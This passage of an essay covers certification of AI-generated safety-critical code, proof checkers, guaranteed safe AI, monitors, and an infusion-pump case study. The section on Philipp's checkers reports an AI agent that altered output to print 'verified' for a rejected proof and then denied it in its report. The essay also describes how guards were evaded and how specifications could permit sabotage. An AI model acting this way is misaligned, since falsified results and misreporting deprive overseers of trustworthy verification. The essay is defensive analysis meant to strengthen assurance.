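So under the present text, qualifying only the checker could be enough to let an unqualified AI model write the code. But full verification requires more than the checker does. Before the code could be approved, people would still have to trace it, look for extraneous parts, deal with the compiler and test the software on its hardware. They would also have to confirm that the formal requirements are right and complete, including any the AI wrote. Projects that prove some functions and test others face a further difficulty. According to *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof*, by Le, Correnson and colleagues, engineers have no shared method for judging the coverage of both together.

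DO-178C requires evidence that software meets each of its requirements. For the security software that Philipp described, those requirements include how many bits FrodoKEM must pack and the order in which SSH must hash its four items. The proofs covered neither, so a project following DO-178C would still have had to test both.

In November 2026 AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertised GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs. Military Embedded Systems had earlier described a detailed process for replacing some DO-178C tests with SPARK proofs. The process's developers had discussed it with EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, for "future applicants".

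### Railways, cars and general industry

Railway rules have long encouraged formal proof. The European standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, highly recommends it for software at the two highest safety levels. The standard also requires an independent assessor, whose work is similar to the checks RATP did itself on Paris line 14.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of a software unit only at the two highest safety levels, while it highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level. Its rules for tools are more promising for AI-written code. A company has to consider whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely the company is to notice it. If the company is very likely to notice, the tool needs no qualification, so a strong independent checker could remove the need to qualify the AI.

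NVIDIA has used proofs under this standard. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025) reports that the company chose Ada and SPARK for parts of its operating system for self-driving vehicles and planned to publish the process with AdaCore so that others could follow it. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* discusses a risk that remains after proof, which comes from properties that the prover infers by reading a routine's code, and gives reasons for accepting that risk.

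IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, also recommends formal proof more strongly as the danger increases. It classifies tools by whether they could introduce an error into the software or only miss one. A new standard, ISO 22440, may soon deal with AI tools directly. Its draft includes an appendix on how to classify and qualify them, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

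### What EASA and the FAA have decided so far

Aviation regulators have written mostly about AI that would run on an aircraft, such as a neural network that recognizes a runway. But an AI on the ground can also write an ordinary program that doesn't change in flight and that engineers can read, test and prove correct.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover data-driven systems and allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. In June 2026 EASA proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA treats AI tools as a separate line of work, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists for 2024 to 2027.

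The September paper is therefore EASA's clearest statement on AI that writes software. When a company relies on a tool's output for safety without full and independent verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. This doesn't prohibit AI-written code at any level. The paper is a position paper, not a binding rule, and the phrase "may not require" leaves EASA free to decide otherwise in a particular case.

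The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The agency planned a policy under which companies would disclose early that they were using AI in a system or to write documents. It also gave high priority to research on whether language models could help develop and test software and trace requirements. The models might do this work with more assurance than people, who also make mistakes in it, but the models might invent material.

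The FAA also explained that its usual methods fit AI badly because they depend on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design. The agency was writing about neural networks on aircraft, but a synthesized controller that favors pump 1 for unexplained reasons has the same problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June 2026 on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI with confidence. The main industry standard for airborne AI, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026.

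### The engineer who signs

Certification requires someone to sign the evidence. In the United States, the FAA authorizes individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to find that technical data comply with its regulations, but only within the field it has approved for each engineer. In Europe, compliance verification engineers at the manufacturer have a similar role.

Professional codes restrict what an engineer may sign. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids its members to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. The software engineering code of the computing societies ACM and IEEE Computer Society allows engineers to approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. Many American engineers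 who write software for products need no license, so for them these codes are guidance rather than law.

A proof clearly contributes to a well-founded belief. It is harder to judge whether an engineer directed and controlled the work when a machine made the choices. In a related case, number 24-02, the NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI-assisted drafting tools for design documents and given the results only a cursory review. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the work, meaning real professional control over it, but it did not object to the tools themselves.

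Competence to approve a synthesized controller should mean being able to judge the specification, the assumptions about the environment and what the proof leaves out. It can't require following every step the machine took, because then no engineer could approve compiled code. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can't make these judgments herself, so she should ask a qualified colleague or refuse to sign, even if the design later turns out to be flawless.

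The company can still be liable for a design that no person wrote. In the European Union, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was negligent. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. A court must presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

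A proof could help a manufacturer show that its code met the specification, but a product can meet its specification and still be defective. In many American states, anyone claiming a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Alternating between the hydraulic pumps is an obvious candidate. The manufacturer would have to explain why it had not done so, and would be in a weak position if nobody had considered it.

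### What practitioners name as obstacles

Surveys suggest that certification is not the main obstacle to formal methods. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* lists earlier findings, including a 2009 study of 62 industrial projects that identified high entry costs, tight budgets and tools with too little automation. Other studies found problems with skills, scalability and fit with existing processes. In the paper's own survey of 216 people, respondents were inclined to use formal methods more and thought them useful, but found them hard to use.

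Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol asked 130 experts in 2020 what limits the use of formal methods in industry. About 70% chose engineers' lack of training, and about 60% chose developers' reluctance to change how they work. Most of the experts were researchers, so the second answer is an outside view of developers, like synthesis researchers' explanations for the low use of their tools.

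Certification can still contribute to the obstacles in these lists. To replace an approved testing process, a company must pay to train people in the new one and then persuade the authorities to accept it. Engineers may report this as cost or poor fit with existing processes, even though the rules cause part of it. The surveys were also limited to methods that people apply to their own designs, so they provide little evidence about designs that a machine chose.

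### Protection or habit?

The best argument for the aviation rules is their safety record. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. This record can't show which rules were responsible, because backup systems, trained pilots and much else also prevent accidents. The rules are also expensive to follow, and projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

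The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that the rules are weaker at catching errors in requirements. A function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, so a proof of that would have succeeded. The safety assessment should have caught the danger, but it underestimated the effects of a faulty reading and misjudged how pilots would respond. Moy and Ledinot also observe that errors in systems already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

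This supports the rules that make people examine requirements. Someone would have to check that the requirements are complete, justify the derived ones, and so take responsibility for the choice of pump, and the safety assessors could object. An engineer who refuses to approve a proved design until these steps are complete is protecting passengers, even if her only stated reason is that the rules require them.

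Habit better explains some of the other work. Airbus was using proofs in place of tests years before the standard provided for them, and under DO-333 structural coverage now has no purpose where a proof covers all the behavior. The manual search for unreachable code in a long generated program may be the next candidate for replacement. Such code can't run as long as the program and hardware work properly, although a later change could make it reachable. If someone showed that a generator never produces unreachable code, most of this search would be unnecessary, and a company could propose that demonstration to EASA as an alternative method, as Airbus did with unit proof.

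## What would make AI-produced safety-critical designs acceptable?

An engineer with a good reason to refuse a proved design will accept it only if someone addresses that reason. Another proof checker won't reassure her if she wants to know who will repair the software in ten years, and a signature won't help if she suspects that the specification is missing a requirement. People have proposed a remedy for each of the usual objections, but some work much better than others.

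### Trusting the checker instead of the author

The boldest idea is to judge a design by its proof, regardless of who wrote it. If a small, reliable program can check the proof, the author may be a careless beginner or an AI system that tries to cheat, because a bad proof will fail the check. This is practical because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical problems, reports that no choice of true or false for x and y satisfies all four of these rules:

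1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The solver provides a two-step certificate with its answer. The first step uses rules 1 and 2 to show that x must be true, since otherwise y would have to be both true and false. The second uses rules 3 and 4 to show that if x is true, y still has to be both true and false. A checker can verify this by following the listed rules, without searching. This saves little work with two variables but far more with thousands.

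Verifiers such as Verus accept a program when a solver reports that nothing can violate the specification. Philipp, who had earlier supervised the AI-written security software with the FrodoKEM and SSH defects, wanted to remove the need to trust the solver or the AI. AI agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for a set of certificate checkers. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs.

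Philipp added several safeguards. Once a specification had passed review, the system blocked the programming agents from changing it. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, and different tools verified them. Another agent reran every test from scratch before accepting new work. Each result came with a trust manifest, a list of everything a user still has to trust without proof.

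The verified checkers rejected every false proof in a series of deliberate attacks, and the project exposed faults in three other proof checkers and five solvers. One of those checkers, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as base 8, so it reads −010 as −8 and can find a contradiction where there is none. The verified checkers also certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed for 20 programs. But 17 of those programs were the project's own examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so the method may work less well on other people's code.

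The tools that enforced the safeguards did worse, and attacks got past them in six places. In one attack, an AI agent altered the function that prints the result, so that it could print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected. The agent wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp closed these gaps, but the guards still run under the same user account as the agents they restrict. If this approach is used for a safety-critical design, the guards should be where the agents can't reach them.

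Using several checkers is a good way to address doubts about any one of them, as long as they don't share mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If two such checkers fail independently, both will accept about one bad proof in a million. If a tenth of their mistakes have a shared cause, both will accept about one in 10,000. The two checkers in each of Philipp's pairs used different verification tools, but the agents were all models from one family, and those that wrote the second checker had read the specifications and proofs for the first. He suggests having a different model family write one checker in each pair, which would probably help more than adding a third checker written by the same model.

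### Reviewing only the specification

People who read neither the code nor the proofs depend heavily on the specification, and Philipp's project shows how hard it is to get one right. The agents had to specify the meaning of an internal language that Verus uses. Their specification failed four of its six reviews, although the project's own tests had passed completely every time. Separate AI agents did the reviews and found the errors by constructing counterexamples. One was a file in which two parts of the system read the same name differently and so certified a false result.

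A specification can also permit sabotage. The specification for one of Philipp's checkers requires only that every proof the checker accepts be valid. A checker that rejects valid proofs whenever it receives a secret signal would satisfy this, and so would one that sends a copy of its input to an outsider. Philipp did not build either, but he points out that only a review of the specification could stop them.

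People can reasonably leave the proofs to several good checkers, but reading the specification carefully is not enough. They could also ask an AI system from another company to write the worst program that still meets the specification. If that program is unacceptable, the specification needs another requirement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A specification for a proof checker concerns only data inside a computer. In 2024 David Dalrymple and others proposed a similar approach, called guaranteed safe AI, for AI systems that affect the physical world. It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI system cannot act directly, because a gatekeeper allows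 only proposals that come with a valid proof.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who worked on the proposal, explains that it can leave a quantity open within a range as long as the true value lies inside. Let R be everything that can really happen, M everything the model allows, and A everything acceptable. The verifier proves that M lies within A. If R also lies within M, then

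R ⊆ M ⊆ A

and nothing unacceptable can happen.

Suppose each turn of a drug pump's motor delivers about 1 mL, and a patient must get no more than 10 mL in an hour. If the model allows for up to 1.1 mL per turn, the software can permit nine turns an hour, because 9 × 1.1 = 9.9. If a more cautious model allows for up to 1.5 mL, the software can permit only six. But if the engineers chose 1.1 and worn tubing delivers 1.2 mL per turn, nine turns deliver 10.8 mL. The patient gets an overdose even though the proof is valid, because the real pump delivers more per turn than the model allows for.

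The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been developing the idea since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It first hoped to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities.

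ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and that Ammann took over as director. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents produce proofs, and makes cybersecurity the first application. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. By December, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles. The teams have to prove the software's main security properties under stated assumptions, and a separate team then attacks each finished system.

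HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent for attacking proved software. Its proved components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But an operating system is easier to describe exactly than a patient. ARIA says it changed direction because cybersecurity is urgent and gives faster feedback, so the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems have failed. Hospitals may have to wait longer for results because of it, although Ammann's thesis still lists medical device controllers among the possible applications.

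### Can anyone specify harm?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification is unlikely to provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, partly because physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks guaranteed safe AI only moves the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

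Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He believes that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models and design rules for their own fields. He also argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for a bridge or a pump, because its designers can limit what it can do and measure the few quantities that matter.

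The answer is much weaker when a system can affect many other things. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Even ordinary requests might trigger one, so the specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world could go wrong. The commenter thought this was out of reach even for software, and much harder for biology.

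Omohundro answered a similar criticism by narrowing the question. For a machine that synthesizes DNA, he proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that a gatekeeper check that the machine makes nothing else. A program would then not have to work out which sequences are dangerous. Listing what is permitted seems to be the best available strategy for specifying harm. It works where people can write such a list without making the machine useless, though the board can still make mistakes.

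In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. No proof can establish that about a real machine without assumptions about how the machine and its surroundings behave. One critic of Ammann's post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. That seems true of some advocates. It barely weakens the case for proving a narrow safety function correct, and Ammann doesn't present the approach as a complete solution to the risks of AI.

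### Readable designs, recorded reasons and explanations

Rewriting a design is a promising way to make it easier to understand, and checkers make rewriting much safer than it used to be. An AI system can try to shorten a program any number of times, since the checker will reject any version that violates the specification. The compact edition of the Riemann proof shows how much shorter a rewrite can sometimes be. But rewriting a controller may change behavior that the specification leaves open. The supplier should therefore either prove that the old and new versions behave identically or list the differences.

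Recording reasons is harder when a machine made the choices. Ammann's programme plans to keep an AI system's abandoned attempts as well as the successful one, and to let people inspect where each choice came from. An engineer could then see which alternatives the machine had actually tried. If the machine dropped a slower, gentler way of starting a motor because it couldn't finish the proof in time, the record should give that as the reason.

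Good explanations can also cause problems. O'Brien and colleagues summarize experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law school entrance test questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, including bad advice, and their results were no better than with the advice alone.

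The finding suggests that explanations shouldn't be judged by how reassuring people find them, although the people studied were not engineers reviewing controllers. Researchers should test whether an explanation helps reviewers reject bad designs. O'Brien and colleagues also mention evidence that people over-rely on an AI less often if they have to work on the problem before seeing its answer, although this takes more effort. An engineer could write down what a pump should do in ten awkward situations before looking at what the design does and why.

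### Someone to answer for the result

Naming a responsible person takes little effort, so it can easily become a formality. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails even though they had little control over it. An engineer would be in this position if they signed for an AI-written controller without the time to study its specification, or without the power to stop its release.

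A firm can usually take responsibility better than an individual, because it can pay compensation and keep people who know the system. It should promise to investigate failures, correct the specification when it is wrong, and maintain the software for as long as customers use it. Some of these promises are easier to make with a proof, because the firm then knows exactly what it is promising about the code. The contract should cover who pays if a sensor doesn't behave as everyone assumed, because a proof doesn't settle that.

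Ammann's thesis leaves open which institutions could keep such technology accountable and open to challenge once it is in use. Ammann also notes that a proof's value is limited by how many parties are willing to act on it, and that people who didn't produce the proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. None of the remedies for unclear responsibility has been tested the way Philipp tested his checkers.

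### Monitors, trials and safety cases

Engineers can also limit what they have to trust. In a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a simple monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simple backup before the situation becomes dangerous. Ammann's programme plans to use the same combination. The complex controller can then be unreadable, as long as people understand the monitor and the backup.

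The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose the drug pump can deliver 20 mL a minute at full speed, and its safety valve takes three seconds to close. Up to 1 mL can flow in that time, so with a limit of 10 mL an hour the monitor must start closing the valve once the patient has had 9 mL. In general, it must act before

V + d > 10

where V is the volume in mL delivered in the past hour and d is the most that could still flow while the valve closes. An engineer can check this rule in a few minutes, however long the rest of the software is.

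A monitor is less useful if it depends on the same sensor as the controller, because one fault can then give both wrong readings. Shutting down may also be dangerous. A patient who needs a drug to maintain her blood pressure could die if the pump stops, so the backup might have to continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed and sound an alarm. Someone has to make that medical decision for each drug.

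A monitor is useful even when a design comes with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when that model is wrong, for example when the tubing delivers more than it should. The critic of Ammann's post objected that a monitor would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee, but this is a better argument against using the word "guaranteed" than against including a monitor.

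Limited trials help to find wrong assumptions. A hospital could first run the new software alongside the old without letting it control anything, then use it for drugs where a mistake would do little harm. However, trials are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose 100 pumps run day and night for 30 days, or 72,000 hours in total, without a failure. By a standard rule of thumb, the hospital can then be 95 percent confident that the pumps fail, on average, less than three times in 72,000 hours, or once in 24,000. With 100 pumps in constant use, that would still allow a failure every ten days. A proof complements a trial well because it covers the rare inputs that the trial would miss.

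A safety case brings such evidence together. Its main claim might be that an infusion pump is acceptably safe for use on a general ward. The safety case divides this into smaller claims about the software, sensors, alarms and staff, and gives evidence for each. The proof supports only the claim about the software, so a reader can see what other evidence is needed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case.

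Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A proof could encourage the same attitude, so at least one reviewer should be assigned to look for reasons to reject the case.

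### An infusion pump with a proof

Suppose a manufacturer offers a hospital a drug pump with an AI-generated interlock, the software that decides when the motor may run. Two independent checkers have accepted a proof that the interlock meets its specification, which has three requirements: the motor must be off whenever the sensor reports air in the tube, the pump must deliver at most 10 mL in any hour, and after an alarm the motor must stay off until a nurse presses a button.

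The hospital's engineer should ask these questions, in this order:

| | Question | What the proof supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which injuries must the interlock prevent, and is there a requirement for each? | Nothing |
| 2 | What unwanted behavior do the requirements still allow? | Nothing, though similar tools can search for examples |
| 3 | Does the code meet the requirements? | The answer, once someone she trusts has rerun the checkers |
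| 4 | Is this the code that runs in our pumps? | Part of the answer, if the proof also covers the compiler |
| 5 | What must be true of the sensors, motor and memory? | A list of assumptions, but no evidence that they hold |
| 6 | What happens if an assumption fails? | Nothing, unless another proof covers that case |
| 7 | Can nurses use the pump correctly on a busy ward? | Nothing |
| 8 | Why these limits, and what can we safely change? | A way to check a new version, but no reasons |
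| 9 | Who will repair the software and answer for injuries? | Nothing |

She should start with the injuries because the later answers are of little use if an important requirement is missing. One is missing here, because the specification limits the volume of liquid but the patient's safety depends on the amount of drug in it. If a nurse hangs a bag with 5 mg per mL instead of 1 mg per mL, the pump can deliver 50 mg in an hour instead of 10 mg and still meet the specification. The manufacturer could add a limit in milligrams, but the software would have to get the concentration from a barcode or from what the nurse types.

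Asking the second question reveals another danger. The requirements allow the pump to deliver the entire 10 mL in 30 seconds at full speed and then stop for the rest of the hour. With some drugs, this could kill the patient. A pump that never runs also meets all three requirements, so the specification should state when the pump has to deliver as well as when it must stop.

If the manufacturer fixes these problems and proves the new version, the engineer can leave the code to the checkers. To make sure that her pumps run the proven code, she needs a record of how the manufacturer built it and a digital fingerprint that she can compare with the installed software. She should then examine the assumptions closely. The proof may assume, for example, that the pump never loses its count of how much it has delivered. If the battery fails and the count restarts at zero, the patient could get another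 10 mL in the same hour.

An infusion pump design should also be tested in real trials with nurses. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. Besides software defects, the FDA found confusing screens and mechanical and electrical failures. On some pumps, a single key press could register more than once, which might turn a 10 into a 100. An interlock with a suitable limit might stop the overdose, but a proof about the interlock can't show that the nurse meant to enter the number on the screen.

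Much of this has a research precedent. In 2011 BaekGyu Kim, Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues took an FDA reference model of a pain-relief pump, verified a version of it against the FDA's safety requirements, and generated code from it automatically. They then connected the code to a real pump and tested whether it still behaved like the model. If the engineer gets similar evidence, a separate monitor and a firm that will maintain the software, she has good reason to begin a limited trial of the interlock, even though an AI system wrote it. She should send the interlock back if it comes with only the proof.

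### When people trust a proof too much

Sending a design back takes time, so a busy buyer may skip her questions if the design is labeled "formally verified." That label can be weak evidence that the design is correct. In Lahiri's experiment, the unrestricted agent obtained proofs for buggy programs as often as for correct ones, and it was right only half the time when it declared a program correct. A language model that gave its opinion without a proof was right 72 percent of the time, though buyers would probably have found the proofs more convincing.

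Even an honest supplier can provide a valid proof about the wrong problem. Philipp describes a solver that ignored commands to withdraw part of a problem, so it solved a different problem from the one intended. It produced a valid proof, which his verified checker accepted.

People may also check less once they feel confident. O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals in which those with more confidence in an AI tool reported examining its output less critically. The survey can't show which caused the other, but it gives suppliers no reason to assume that buyers will read more than the badge.

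A better label would look like Philipp's trust manifest. For the pump, it would start with the dangers that the proof doesn't cover, then give the three requirements in ordinary language, the assumptions about the hardware, and the fingerprint of the code. Nobody has shown that buyers would read it, so regulators should find out. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-rays to check whether screeners are paying attention. A regulator could likewise occasionally give reviewers a test design with a valid proof but an important requirement missing. If most of them approved it, the proofs would be making reviews worse.
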